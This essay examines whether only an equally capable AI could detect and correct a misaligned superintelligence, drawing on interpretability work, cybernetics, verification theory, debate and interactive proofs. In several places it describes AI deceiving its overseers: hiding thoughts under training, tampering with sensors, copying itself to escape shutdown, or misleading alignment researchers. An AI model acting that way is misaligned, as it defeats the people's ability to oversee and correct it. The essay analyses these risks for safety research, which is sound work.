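# Could only an equally capable AI check or correct a misaligned superintelligence?

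## The argument and the terms it uses

AI alignment is research that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. A system that pursues other aims is misaligned. Much of the worry in the field is about misalignment in a superintelligence, a system that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly all intellectual work. No such system exists yet. Some people think that only an AI of about the same ability could find and correct a superintelligence's misalignment, and that humans would have no more insight into that second AI than into the first. The equal-aligner thesis is the claim that only an equal can do this work. An aligner is anyone or anything that checks and corrects another system's aims, such as a person, a software tool or another AI.

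The view starts from how developers make modern AI. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations. Its weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that determine what it does with an input. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, have billions or even trillions of them (Quanta Magazine, 2025). Activations are the numbers the network computes while it processes a particular input, so they change with every question while the weights stay the same. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, say in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* on the book's website that activations bear on what an AI is thinking, while weights bear on the harder question of why it thinks that.

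An automatic procedure called training sets the network's weights, which start out random. Training runs the network on examples, measures how far its output is from the desired output, and adjusts the weights in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this many times. Grace, Young and Hart (2024), in *Argument for AI x-risk from powerful black boxes*, describe this as repeatedly modifying random systems in the direction of desired behaviour.

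*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways misalignment can arise. Developers may specify the goal badly, so that the system satisfies it as written but not as intended. Or they may specify it perfectly and still get a network with a different goal, which happens to produce the right behaviour throughout training and safety testing but leads to different behaviour afterwards. This second problem is called goal misgeneralization. Because such a network would behave as well on the tests as a sound one, passing them doesn't show that a network is aligned.

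### The five steps

The argument for the equal-aligner thesis, and for the gloomy conclusion that goes with it, runs as follows.

1. A network's behaviour comes from training, not from written instructions.
2. Humans therefore cannot find an unwanted thought in it and delete it.
3. To correct a mind, one must understand it.
4. Only an equal can understand a superintelligence.
5. That equal is itself a trained black box.

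A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs an observer can see but whose inner workings they cannot explain. If all five steps hold, humans must trust one black box's assessment of another.

Yudkowsky and Soares make nearly all of this argument in *Why not just read the AI's thoughts?*, another page of their website. They are answering people in the industry who expect to catch a deceptive AI by reading its thoughts, with help from other AIs if there are too many for humans to follow. They reply that if brilliant human scientists can't work out what an AI is thinking, weak AIs will probably have trouble too, and an AI smart enough to do it is liable to be dangerous itself. They call this a "chicken-and-egg problem" and conclude that humanity should back off from building such systems.

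Others accept step 1 without following the argument to its conclusion. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, fully accepts it in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He writes that an ordinary program does what it does because a human programmed it to, whereas developers grow an AI model more than they build it. He nevertheless bet that within five to ten years humans would have a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI. The black-box argument that Grace and colleagues set out also uses step 1, but it moves directly from there to the risk of catastrophic side effects, without involving an equally capable AI.

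### One line of code and a network for the same task

The one-line program `return (a + b) % 113` adds two whole numbers between 0 and 112 and gives the remainder after division by 113. For 100 and 20 it returns 7. Suppose somebody inserts a bad rule just above that line, `if a == 50: return 0`. A programmer who reads the code can tell, without running it, that the rule gives the wrong answer for every pair that begins with 50, except 50 and 63, whose correct answer is 0. Deleting the rule removes the fault and leaves the rest of the program unchanged. A computer can then quickly confirm the repair on all 12,769 possible pairs.

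Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small network to do the same sum, without the bad rule. It was a transformer, the type of network that underlies today's language models, but with only one layer. They trained it on 30% of the pairs, running through them 40,000 times. Early on, the network memorised those pairs and failed on the rest, but after around 10,000 passes it also got nearly all the unseen pairs right. Someone who opens the network's file sees its weights as numbers, including a total of 131,072 in the two matrices of the block that follows the attention step.

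If the training examples had contained the bad rule about 50, the network would presumably have learned it, and there would be no line to delete, since networks tend to spread a concept over many weights. Running all 12,769 pairs would still be as easy as before and would reveal the fault at once. The programmer could then train the network further on corrected examples and run the pairs again. But nobody could locate the rule by looking at the weights, or predict how changing a given weight would affect the other answers.

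To say such things, somebody has to work out the method the network uses. Nanda and colleagues did this for this network through interpretability, the study of what a network's weights and activations represent and compute. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains their findings in plain language. Each number can be pictured as a turn around a circle, with a full turn standing for 113. The number 100 is then 100/113 of a turn, and adding 20/113 of a turn goes past the starting point to 7/113, which gives the right answer, 7.

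The network does this with sines and cosines. It scores every candidate answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), where w is 2πk/113 for some whole number k, and the score peaks when c is correct. A single value of k would leave near-ties. With k = 14, a candidate 8 away from the correct answer scores 0.998 out of 1, but with k = 35 it scores −0.99. The network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed adds up the scores for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and only the correct answer scores high on all of them. To test this explanation, they removed those five frequencies, and performance fell to chance. When they instead removed the other 95% of frequencies, performance improved slightly.

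So people can understand this network, but explaining it took a research paper, while the program could be understood at a glance. The explanation also does not necessarily apply to the next network. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites work in which different training settings produced qualitatively different mechanisms for the same calculation.

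The gap is wider for larger systems. On the page about what experts understand, Yudkowsky and Soares compare present AI with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. Deep Blue was also full of numbers, but its engineers could have fully explained what each one meant and predicted with some confidence what changing it would do.

Being stored as numbers does not by itself make a network impossible to understand. *Reading Made-Up Minds*, an essay on this objection, points out that a compiled program, the form in which a computer runs software, also looks like meaningless numbers to anyone who opens it. Compiled code differs in that someone first wrote a readable source for it, but engineers have tools for recovering readable code when the source is missing. The essay accepts that no one can write a network's weights by hand, but argues that this does not settle whether anyone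 can understand them. Step 1 is about writing the weights and step 2 is about reading them, so the "therefore" between them needs its own defence.

### Unreadable to whom?

Whether a system is a black box depends on who examines it and with what tools. Networks learn multiplication with the same kind of remainder as successfully as addition, but researchers found their method for multiplication harder to read. They had used the Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies. A few frequencies stood out for addition, while all of them appeared for multiplication, which suggested a less interpretable method. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), this difference came from the choice of tool. A version of the transform suited to multiplication gives a sparse pattern for the same weights and shows that the network uses logarithms to convert multiplication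 into addition, as people used to do with printed tables.

"Unreadable by unaided humans" is therefore a modest claim, and true of practically any network one might care about. "Unreadable by anyone" is far stronger, and "unreadable by humans with the best tools they could ever have" falls between the two. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* leans towards this middle claim. It argues that it may be impossible to explain a terabyte-sized model briefly enough for a person to grasp, and that it is only an assumption that the model contains any processes a person could understand.

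Step 4 of the five-step argument has to make the middle claim, that no tool will let humans understand a superintelligence but a sufficiently able mind still could. If nobody could understand a superintelligence, an equal couldn't either, and step 4 would offer no remedy even in principle. If it were beyond only unaided humans, the remedy might be a better instrument, and no equal would be needed.

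### Four tasks under one word

Checking and correcting a misaligned system involves at least four tasks: noticing the misalignment, finding its cause, changing that cause, and confirming that the change worked. Amodei separates most of these tasks when he describes his hope for interpretability. He compares it to a doctor scanning a patient to diagnose a disease, prescribing a drug, then scanning again to check the treatment's progress.

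A small repair from 2024 shows how much noticing an error can differ from finding its cause, fixing it and confirming the fix. Language models at the time were telling people that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Noticing the error required only school arithmetic. Finding the cause required a tool from Transluce, an independent research lab. Transluce had gathered statistics on what kinds of text set off each activation inside a small model, Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, and had trained another AI to summarise them in English. Some of the strongest activations were related to dates, the 9/11 attacks and Bible verses, and in a calendar or a Bible 9.11 does come after 9.9. Asking the question again confirmed that suppressing those activations had corrected the answer, but checking whether the model still handled dates properly would need another test. Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration, and added that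 the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line Python program.

Even noticing a problem could be hard with a misaligned superintelligence, since the system might have reason to look well behaved. There are signs that this is already getting harder with present models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, as writing in September that "alignment auditing is starting to get really hard" and that the work would need new techniques, such as those based on interpretability. Steps 2 and 4 are strongest when applied to locating the problem.

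Step 3 is about changing a system, which is sometimes possible without understanding it. Developers can retrain a network without knowing where the fault lies. Grace and colleagues mention that drug development seems to get by on trial and error, with little grasp of mechanisms. Yudkowsky and Soares stress, however, that reading a mind is a long way from knowing how to change it. On their account, people could have an alarm for bad thoughts and still not know how to build an AI that cares about good things, and training a system until the alarm stops may only teach it to hide the thoughts. If they are right about the hiding, the change is easy to make but hard to confirm, which is also the problem with goal misgeneralization.

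### Strong and weak versions

Each of these tasks may require a different level of ability, so the equal-aligner thesis has stronger and weaker versions. The strong thesis holds that all four tasks require an equal. One weaker thesis holds that only some do. Perhaps humans could notice and confirm but would need an equal to locate the fault, or the reverse. Another weaker thesis depends on the capability gap, which is how far a system exceeds its overseer in ability. The overseer is whichever party judges the system's outputs. On this version, a weaker overseer can cope up to some gap, and an equal is necessary only beyond it. That would leave room for a succession of aligners, each a little weaker than the system it checks. The two restrictions can also be combined, so that each task has its own maximum gap.

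Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and critic of the present course of AI development, holds a version of the argument that applies only to monitoring. He and his co-authors propose a guardrail, an AI that estimates how likely another AI's proposed action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the probability is too high. They require the guardrail to be "at least as cognitively capable as the AI it guards", so that the guarded system can't easily get round it. Waters (2025), in *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI*, reported the same requirement when Bengio launched LawZero, the organisation that is to build such a system. The requirement leaves open who could locate or remove a bad goal.

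Bengio also shows that one can accept something like step 4 and reject step 5. He and his colleagues want to train their guardrail to explain the world and assign probabilities to its explanations, with no goals of its own. They expect its theories to be largely interpretable, so an equally capable AI of this kind would not be another black box. He told Fortune (2026) that three years earlier he had felt "desperate" about where AI was heading, and that his work at LawZero had since made him very confident.

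Experiments in removing a behaviour from a trained network or reading its activations bear on steps 2 and 3. Theorems about weak checkers, experiments with weak overseers, and cases in which developers found and corrected misbehaviour in deployed models bear on step 4. Step 5 depends on the results of trials of AI systems as alignment researchers, and on whether humans can check those systems' work.

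## Informal arguments for and against the need for an equal

Two results from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback that developed in the 1940s and 1950s, seem to support steps 3 and 4 of the argument. Both concern how much a controller must have in common with what it controls, and people who doubt that humans could keep control of a superintelligence sometimes cite them.

### The law of requisite variety

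W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, set out the law in his 1956 textbook *An Introduction to Cybernetics*. He used "variety" to mean the number of different possibilities in a set. In his model, a disturbance hits a system, a controller picks a response, and the disturbance and response together determine the outcome. Ashby showed that if no response gives the same outcome for two different disturbances, the number of different outcomes can't fall below the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses, however well the controller chooses. With twelve disturbances and three responses, for example, there are at least four different outcomes.

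For example, a greenhouse is at 20 °C in ordinary weather. A cold night lowers the temperature by 10 degrees, and a hot day raises it by 10. The controller can cool the greenhouse by 10 degrees, heat it by 10, or do nothing.

| Weather | Cool | Do nothing | Heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold night | 0° | 10° | 20° |
| Ordinary | 10° | 20° | 30° |
| Hot day | 20° | 30° | 40° |

If the plants need exactly 20 degrees, the controller needs all three responses. Without the heater, the best it can do is 20 degrees in ordinary and hot weather and 10 on cold nights. Two outcomes is the minimum under the law, since three disturbances divided by two responses is 1.5, which rounds up to two.

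Now suppose the plants thrive anywhere from 10 to 20 degrees. The controller then needs only two responses, cooling the greenhouse on hot days and leaving it alone otherwise. If the plants tolerate 10 to 30 degrees, doing nothing always works. The weather is the same in all three cases, but the number of responses the controller needs falls from three to one as the acceptable temperature range widens.

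More generally, let f(d, r) be the outcome when disturbance d meets response r, and let G be the set of acceptable outcomes. A set of responses is sufficient if, for every d, it contains a response r for which f(d, r) is in G. The requisite variety is the size of the smallest sufficient set.

This definition does not measure intelligence. A thermostat cannot predict the weather, yet one with two or three settings can still regulate a room's temperature. If people cared only that a superintelligence did no catastrophic damage, switching it off might be an acceptable response to every disturbance, so they would need no other.

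That works only as long as the switch does. The greenhouse table is fixed in advance, whereas a misaligned superintelligence could add rows that nobody had thought of, or change what a response achieves, for instance by copying itself elsewhere before anyone reached for the switch. So the law does help explain why a weaker party might run out of responses. The weaker party may also run out of time, because even a perfectly honest system might refer its hard decisions to people faster than they could answer. But only the decisions that affect outcomes people care about matter here, and their number could stay steady while the system's total activity grew.

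### The good regulator theorem

In 1970, Roger Conant and Ashby published a theorem under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". The theorem may seem to imply that whatever regulates a superintelligence must contain something as complicated as the superintelligence.

The theorem's definitions don't support this. Conant and Ashby call a regulator good if it makes outcomes as predictable as possible. They measure this by entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each outcome. Entropy is zero when the same outcome always occurs. A model is a rule that assigns a response to each state of the system. They prove that the simplest of the best regulators always gives the same response to the same state. Suppose a regulator sometimes gave different responses to the same state, and these led to different outcomes. Shifting all those cases to whichever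 outcome was already more common overall would make the outcomes more predictable, so the regulator can't have been one of the best. If the responses led to the same outcome, the regulator would be simpler if it always gave just one of them.

In the greenhouse that must stay at 20 degrees, the model is a list of three rules, with nothing about how weather works: heat when it is cold, cool when it is hot, and otherwise do nothing. The theorem also doesn't address whether the steady outcome is desirable, so a regulator that reliably held a greenhouse at a lethal temperature would count as good.

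Conant and Ashby's theorem therefore supports step 3, that correcting a mind requires understanding it, only if "understanding" means no more than being able to tell the relevant states apart and having a response for each. With a superintelligence this could still be very hard, since the two states an aligner would most want to distinguish, "aligned" and "misaligned but behaving well for now", may look identical from outside. The aligner would need an instrument that does for these states what the greenhouse controller's thermometer does for temperature, but the theorem gives no reason to think that only an equal could build one.

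### Checking an answer and finding one

A common argument against step 4 is that checking an answer takes less ability than finding it. For example, 8,051 is the product of two primes. Finding the smaller one by dividing by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on takes 23 attempts, while checking the answer, 83 and 97, takes one multiplication. The difference grows quickly with the size of the number. For a suitably chosen 600-digit number, no publicly known method would find the factors on existing computers in any reasonable time, but a laptop can multiply them in a fraction of a second. In factoring, then, the checker can be far weaker than the finder and still never accept a wrong answer.

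The claim that a plan is safe is harder to check than a factoring answer, because safety has no exact standard of success that anyone can apply. Anyone can multiply 83 by 97 to check the result, even if a liar supplied the factors. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, made a similar point about shopping in the discussion under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024). He said he could not write down a test that a fridge would pass if and only if it were the best one for him by his own long-term values. Even a purported mathematical proof wouldn't help, since he doesn't understand his values well enough to tell whether its assumptions about them are right. Another commenter added that the difficulty has little to do with computing power, because if Wentworth could write down a quick way to score a fridge, he could easily score them all and take the best.

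The claim that a plan is safe also has a different logical form from the claim that 8,051 has factors other than 1 and itself. One example proves that 8,051 has such factors, but proving a plan safe means ruling out every circumstance in which it does serious harm. The arithmetical counterpart is the claim that 8,053 has no factors except 1 and itself. This is true, but nobody can prove it by producing a pair of numbers, and the obvious way to check is to try all 24 primes below 90. Mathematicians eventually found short, easily checked proofs that a number is prime, but they needed theorems about primes to do it. Formal proofs show that weak checkers can check strong provers, but these proofs apply to claims with an exact mathematical statement.

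A claim that a plan is *un*safe is more like the claim about 8,051, because anyone who finds a circumstance in which the plan would cause harm can point to it. A weak checker might therefore do better to ask a strong system for objections to a plan than for reassurance about it.

### Christiano and Wentworth

*Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, responds to Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect disaster, one of which was that humans couldn't verify an AI's contributions to alignment research. Christiano considers this probably wrong and "clearly overconfident", because in research and development "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He presents this as practical experience and, as with most items in his post, gives little argument for it.

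His case also depends on timing. He expects AI systems that can suggest ideas, spot problems in them and propose changes well before systems that can double the pace of AI research. By the time AI can double that pace, he thinks, it could also greatly accelerate alignment research. He thinks developers can use training to search for an AI that raises compelling objections to other AIs' proposals, so people need not rely on these systems' goodwill. He also does not foresee a sudden jump from overseeing a weak system to overseeing a vastly stronger one, since developers would keep training as intelligence gradually increased.

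Christiano also makes several concessions. He doubts that anyone could build a fixed reward (the score an AI learns to increase) that would be safe for an arbitrarily smart AI to maximize, and he is most hopeful about rewards that get "smarter in parallel" with the AI. In a footnote, he describes an AI that tampers with sensors in ways so unfamiliar that people wouldn't recognize the tampering even after a very long examination. He adds that most known ways of training an AI to answer questions beyond human reach seem to be limited to questions that humans could answer with much more computing power. He also says that easy verification is not part of his central plan. These views put him close to the weaker thesis that an overseer can cope with a capability gap up to some size, and so must become more capable as the system does.

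In his post, Wentworth tries to trace nearly all his disagreements with Christiano to this question. He considers his keyboard, desk, carpet and refrigerator, and estimates that most of them are worse than they should be in ways he failed to notice, and that he would gladly have paid for better ones. For example, a badly placed screen makes him hold his head at an awkward angle, but he doesn't notice the angle, and when his neck gets sore he has to investigate to find out why. Since buyers don't know what to look for, manufacturers have little reason to get these things right. He describes the delegator's own incompetence as the bottleneck, and expects alignment work that humans delegate to AI to go wrong in the same way, with important flaws that aren't obvious.

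He adds the example of a contractor who returns a large amount of code. The customer would like to know that it does what they want and has no security holes. Software can prove such things, but stating precisely what the customer wants in the form the software requires takes at least as much work as writing the code.

Several readers objected that Wentworth was attacking the claim that verification is *easy*, while Christiano's claim is that it is *easier* than generation. One said that hidden faults in his fridge would matter only if designing a better fridge from scratch were easier than noticing them. Another listed things he could judge but couldn't make, including a watertight bottle and a working pepper grinder. Commenters also doubted Wentworth's portrayal of Christiano. One said that Christiano is good at hiring because he knows how hard it is to verify that someone is good at their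 job.

Wentworth's best reply is that if a system has even one property that is both hard to verify and necessary for human survival, checking everything else won't help. His candidates include strategic deception, whether the system builds another AI, and whether its notion of "human" will extend to new situations as ours does. His argument seems right, because checking can be easier than doing the work and still be hard. Relative ease makes delegation worthwhile when a mistake causes only a sore neck, but when one mistake may be fatal, people need to know how often the checker misses something. They can't learn that by comparing the difficulty of checking with the difficulty of doing the work themselves.

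But none of this shows that the checker must be an equal. Wentworth's customer doesn't know what to want or where to look, and a genius who didn't know what Wentworth wanted from a fridge couldn't check the choice either. Wentworth still gives some real probability to humans successfully handing most alignment work to AI, though he doesn't expect it.

### A dilemma about AI aligners

In chapter 11 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares make a separate argument against handing alignment work to an AI. Using AI to align AI is often called "superalignment", a name OpenAI gave to a research plan in 2023. According to *IABIED paradigm confusion and overconfidence*, a critical review, the book distinguishes two versions. In the weak version, AI only helps people understand whether an AI is aligned. In the strong version, AI does all the alignment work. *Why I don't believe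 Superalignment will work*, a post that shares the book's pessimism, reports that Yudkowsky and Soares think AI can probably do some interpretability work and that they welcome this.

Their dilemma, quoted in another critical response, *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, is about the strong version. They argue that a human-level AI couldn't solve the alignment problem and, if honest, would say so. An AI that could solve it would have to surpass humanity's geniuses, and would be "too smart, too dangerous, and would not be trustworthy". In their view, nobody should build or trust such an AI before solving alignment, and by then there would be no need for it.

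This dilemma resembles steps 4 and 5, but it concerns how able the aligner must be to solve a research problem, whereas the equal-aligner thesis concerns how able it must be relative to the superintelligence. An AI somewhat better than the best human scientists might solve the research problem and still be far weaker than the superintelligence it was meant to align. One could therefore accept the whole dilemma and reject the equal-aligner thesis.

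Equal ability wouldn't be sufficient, even if it were necessary. A superintelligence that could rewrite its own weights would be able to correct itself, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect this to help. In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page of their book's website, they argue that such an AI would fix whatever it regarded as a flaw, and if it didn't care about human welfare, it wouldn't regard that as one. They point out that a serial killer who becomes more intelligent and disciplined doesn't necessarily become kinder and is likely to become more dangerous. A second superintelligence appointed to correct the first would likewise need the right aims as well as the ability, and somebody would have to establish that it had those aims.

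### The period before superintelligence

The philosopher William MacAskill replied to the dilemma in his 2025 review of the book. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes a passage in which he accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of skipping the crucial period between AI of roughly human ability and strong superintelligence. He thinks humans would first have to align or control an AI just short of general human ability, then work with that AI to align the next one, and so on, so it is a mistake to ask whether humans can align a strong superintelligence. During this period developers could use vast amounts of AI labour, and they would learn much more about what the first superintelligences will be like.

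*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* makes the same reply. It argues that 10,000 emulations of the most competent and trustworthy researchers, running at ten times human speed, could do far more research in a matter of months than the whole field has done so far. None of them would have to surpass a genius. It would be enough to have agents that people could trust with machine-learning research tasks that take a person a year, and each generation would then align a slightly more capable successor. The post also suggests how a weaker AI could train a stronger one. The weaker AI could collect hard forecasting questions from historical records, withhold the answers, and use them to grade the stronger AI's forecasts, which wouldn't require it to be the more capable of the two.

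If this is right, the first half of the dilemma fails, because enough work by human-level AIs could solve what no single one of them could. A colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) denies this in the reply to MacAskill. He or she expects "basically none" when estimating how much alignment progress humans and AIs short of superhuman ability could make while companies raced towards superintelligence. The reply argues that human researchers today mostly patch individual misbehaviours without understanding their causes, and that doing better would take a new understanding of how intelligence works. A slightly superhuman AI working on this might also be stumped, visibly fail, confidently lead people in the wrong direction, or realize that helping was against its own interests. On this view, an AI that isn't smart enough to notice that its aims differ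 from ours is probably not smart enough for the job.

The same reply argues that gradual progress doesn't remove the danger. If a ruler gives his general only one new soldier a day, the general will still eventually have an army large enough for a coup, and tests done when he couldn't have succeeded are little evidence of what he will do when he can. This is a good objection to any plan that relies on behaviour alone to confirm that a correction has worked. But it applies just as much when an equal does the checking. Only the general's opportunity has changed, and a second general of the same talent who watched him beforehand would have seen the same good behaviour.

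*Why I don't believe Superalignment will work* adds that a slow approach to superintelligence isn't enough, because AI would also have to become good at alignment research before it became dangerous. The post expects AI to become good at making AI more capable first, since that work is easier to specify and verify. It compares the alignment problem to an excavation, where more labour is enough if there is only sand, but there may be bedrock underneath that would take a breakthrough of genius. A commenter thought the strongest objection was that telling good alignment research from research that merely looks good takes a lot of skilled human labour, both when training the AI and when using its results. He found it unlikely that the plan would speed research up more than threefold, and thought it might even slow it down.

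MacAskill answered the MIRI reply in the discussion below it, mainly to say that it got his views wrong. He had not called for a race, and he favours having the means to slow AI development down. He put the risk of an AI takeover at "high, but not extremely high", giving 1% to 40% as an example of such a range. His best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, three to five years' worth of progress will happen in one, and he gives a 10% to 20% chance to a much larger acceleration. So the period he has in mind would have plenty of AI labour but might be short in calendar time. He still didn't see how anyone could be so confident that all the work done before and during it would be insufficient.

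His argument on that point seems stronger. The dilemma holds only if no number of human-level AIs could do enough in the time they are likely to have. The MIRI reply supports this claim mostly with the field's record so far, which is a reason for pessimism but far from proof. According to Lawfare's review of the book, Yudkowsky and Soares leave several questions open, including what happens before the first superhuman AI. On the other hand, the chain fails if any one handover fails. If each of ten handovers had an independent 95% chance of preserving alignment, all ten would preserve it about 60% of the time. Later generations might repair some of the earlier damage, or they might inherit it and hide it.

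### Chess players, clients and auditors

People on both sides argue from comparisons between humans of unequal skill. An amateur playing a chess grandmaster will lose, often without knowing why, and humanity can be compared to the amateur and a superintelligence to the grandmaster. The comparison mainly illustrates the difficulty of locating a problem, since the amateur usually can't tell which quiet move created the threat. The amateur can notice some problems, but not always in time. Anyone who knows the rules spots an illegal move at once and also recognizes checkmate, though by then it is too late. The comparison doesn't cover changing the grandmaster or confirming that he has changed.

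Chess also gives both players the same powers, whereas developers have many that their system lacks. They can copy it, put each copy in the same position, take moves back, and inspect its activations while it runs. An amateur with these powers would do much better against a grandmaster, provided the grandmaster's copies played in rehearsal as the grandmaster would in the real game.

*Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (Wentworth, posting as johnswentworth, 2023) argues that people who pay for mental work they couldn't do themselves get poor results by default. Jonathan Paulson objected in the comments that this would rule out most white-collar jobs, and that Apple makes iPhones even though Tim Cook couldn't design one by himself. Wentworth answered that when outsourcing succeeds, it is usually because the buyer could have done the work, wants a standardized product, or only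 needs to keep up appearances. Medicine works partly because doctors have some idea when other doctors are getting it wrong, while placebos easily fool patients. This supports using equals as checkers, although the patients who benefit from the checking are not doctors themselves.

Wentworth's uncle, who is in the septic business, hired someone to write a simple app for keeping track of his customers, and it came out slow and buggy. Another commenter, Simon Fischer, pointed out that one needn't be able to code to see that. Wentworth agreed and said that his uncle had noticed, but couldn't tell a competent developer from an incompetent one. In this case, the non-expert noticed the problem and could presumably have confirmed that a new version ran faster, but he couldn't find or fix the bugs himself.

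A commenter called DirectedEvolution offered larger-scale examples. Apollo 11 was hard to engineer, but it was easy to see the astronauts land on the Moon and come home. Louis XV had plenty of money and honours to offer but couldn't have bought a smallpox vaccine, because his age had no standard way to evaluate whether a medicine worked. A conventional trial was later enough to show that the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 did. The method of testing had changed, and an official who relies on a trial today needn't be cleverer than Louis XV. DirectedEvolution and Wentworth agreed that alignment has no such method yet. Wentworth advised humans to learn more about alignment themselves, because the more they understand, the more they can verify of what they delegate.

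An auditor's job is to check people who know more than he does about their business. He can catch a firm misstating its accounts even if he would be hopeless at running it. He notices misstatements and, once the firm has corrected its books, confirms the corrections. He sometimes traces where a false figure came from, but changing how the firm behaves is up to its managers, its owners or a court. He can do his job because the law gives him access to the files and because he can compare them with records the firm doesn't control, such as the bank's statement of a balance.

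This advantage disappears when the firm supplies all the evidence. A commenter on Wentworth's 2024 post brought up FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that experienced investors had considered an excellent investment until it collapsed in 2022. These investors were hardly less intelligent than the people running FTX, but that did not protect them, because much of what they saw was what FTX chose to show them.

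## Theorems in which a weak party checks or repairs a strong one

The interactive proof, which two groups of researchers invented independently in 1985, is a purer version of the FTX investors' predicament. A verifier with limited computing power questions a prover that has unlimited power but may lie. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of a true claim, but no prover may convince it of a false one, except with a small probability that the verifier can reduce by asking more questions.

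### Questioning a prover of unlimited power

The standard example concerns graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. Suppose the prover claims that two graphs are *not* isomorphic. Like the claim that 8,053 has no factors except 1 and itself, this is true only if every possibility fails, and for graphs with 20 points there are about 2.4 quintillion possible relabellings.

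The verifier secretly flips a coin to pick one of the graphs, relabels its points at random, and asks the prover which graph it picked. If the graphs differ, the relabelled one matches only the graph it came from, and a prover with unlimited power can always tell which. If they are isomorphic, random relabellings of the two look exactly alike, and the prover can only guess. A lying prover therefore has a one-half chance of surviving each round, and a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of surviving 20.

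The verifier only needs to flip coins, shuffle labels and compare the prover's answers with its record of the flips. It never learns how the prover tells the graphs apart. If the graphs are isomorphic, the relabelled graph contains no information about the coin flip, so more intelligence wouldn't help a prover that claims they aren't. A weak verifier can therefore catch a far stronger prover in a lie without understanding how it works.

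Adi Shamir proved which questions interactive proofs can settle, in a result known as IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of questions that interactive proofs can settle when the verifier works in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE almost certainly includes questions that would take the verifier astronomically long to answer alone, though nobody has proved this.

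Shamir built on a technique for checking a sum with far too many terms to add up. Suppose a formula has 100 variables, each either 0 or 1, and the prover claims that its values over all 2¹⁰⁰ settings add up to K. The verifier asks for the sum as a function g of the first variable alone, which is a short polynomial, and checks that g(0) + g(1) = K. It then picks a random number r from a billion possible values and asks the prover to justify g(r) in the same way, with one variable fewer. A prover that lied about K must also lie about g to pass this check. If g has degree 3, the false version can agree with the true one at no more than three points, so the chance that the verifier misses the lie in any round is at most three in a billion. After 100 rounds no variables remain, and the verifier computes the formula once itself. The total chance of a successful lie is below one in three million.

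These theorems refute the general idea that only an equal can check a stronger mind's claims. But they require an exact mathematical claim and a verifier that carries out every step correctly. An honest prover may also need powers that no physical machine, including a superintelligence, would have.

### Two debaters and a judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) puts a person in the verifier's place and adds a second AI. Each AI answers the same question, then the two take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The person decides which AI gave the most true, useful information. Only one can win, so each does best by exposing the other's errors.

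"AI safety via debate" gives an example in which Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has no reply that it expects to change the judge's mind. The debate follows a single line of argument, although the full case for either destination would include every point and counterpoint.

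Counting primes shows how debate can help a judge who could never do the whole count. There are 172 primes up to 1,024, with 97 in the lower half of the range and 75 in the upper half. Suppose Alice claims there are 173. She has to say how many are in each half, and at least one of those counts must be wrong. Bob points to a wrong one, Alice splits that half in two, and so on. After ten rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. A debate about the primes up to a trillion would take 40 rounds.

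In the mathematical version, the judge is any polynomial-time procedure. Without a debate, it can settle only questions in P, which are easy to answer. If one AI proposes an answer, the judge can also settle questions in NP, where a correct answer is easy to check. Each further turn by an opponent lets the judge settle questions one level harder, and Irving and colleagues prove that a polynomial number of turns is enough for everything in PSPACE. Interactive proofs reach the same class, but the judge in a debate doesn't need random numbers or algebra, which makes debate better suited to people.

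The proof assumes optimal play, meaning that Bob always finds the wrong half if there is one, however much computation that takes. Irving and colleagues call their complexity results "analogies only" and base the practical case for debate on the claim that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they say has to be tested in each setting.

Debate also partly supports the equal-aligner thesis, since Bob is as capable as Alice. But the judge does not have to trust Bob, because if he accuses Alice falsely, she can win by showing that the accusation is false. This protection depends on both of them trying to win.

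### Flaws that neither debater can find

Elizabeth Barnes and Christiano ran debates with human debaters and judges. They fixed several problems with the rules, but a dishonest debater could still often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. *Debate update* calls this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Prime numbers again provide an example. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors into 100 ranges and claims that each range contains none. Bob can run a fast test that shows the number isn't prime without finding a factor, so he knows that one of Alice's 100 claims is false. But he can't tell which, because repeatedly narrowing the range would mean factoring the number, which is too hard for him. Alice may not know either. If Bob picks a range at random, he will probably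 pick one where she is right, and lose.

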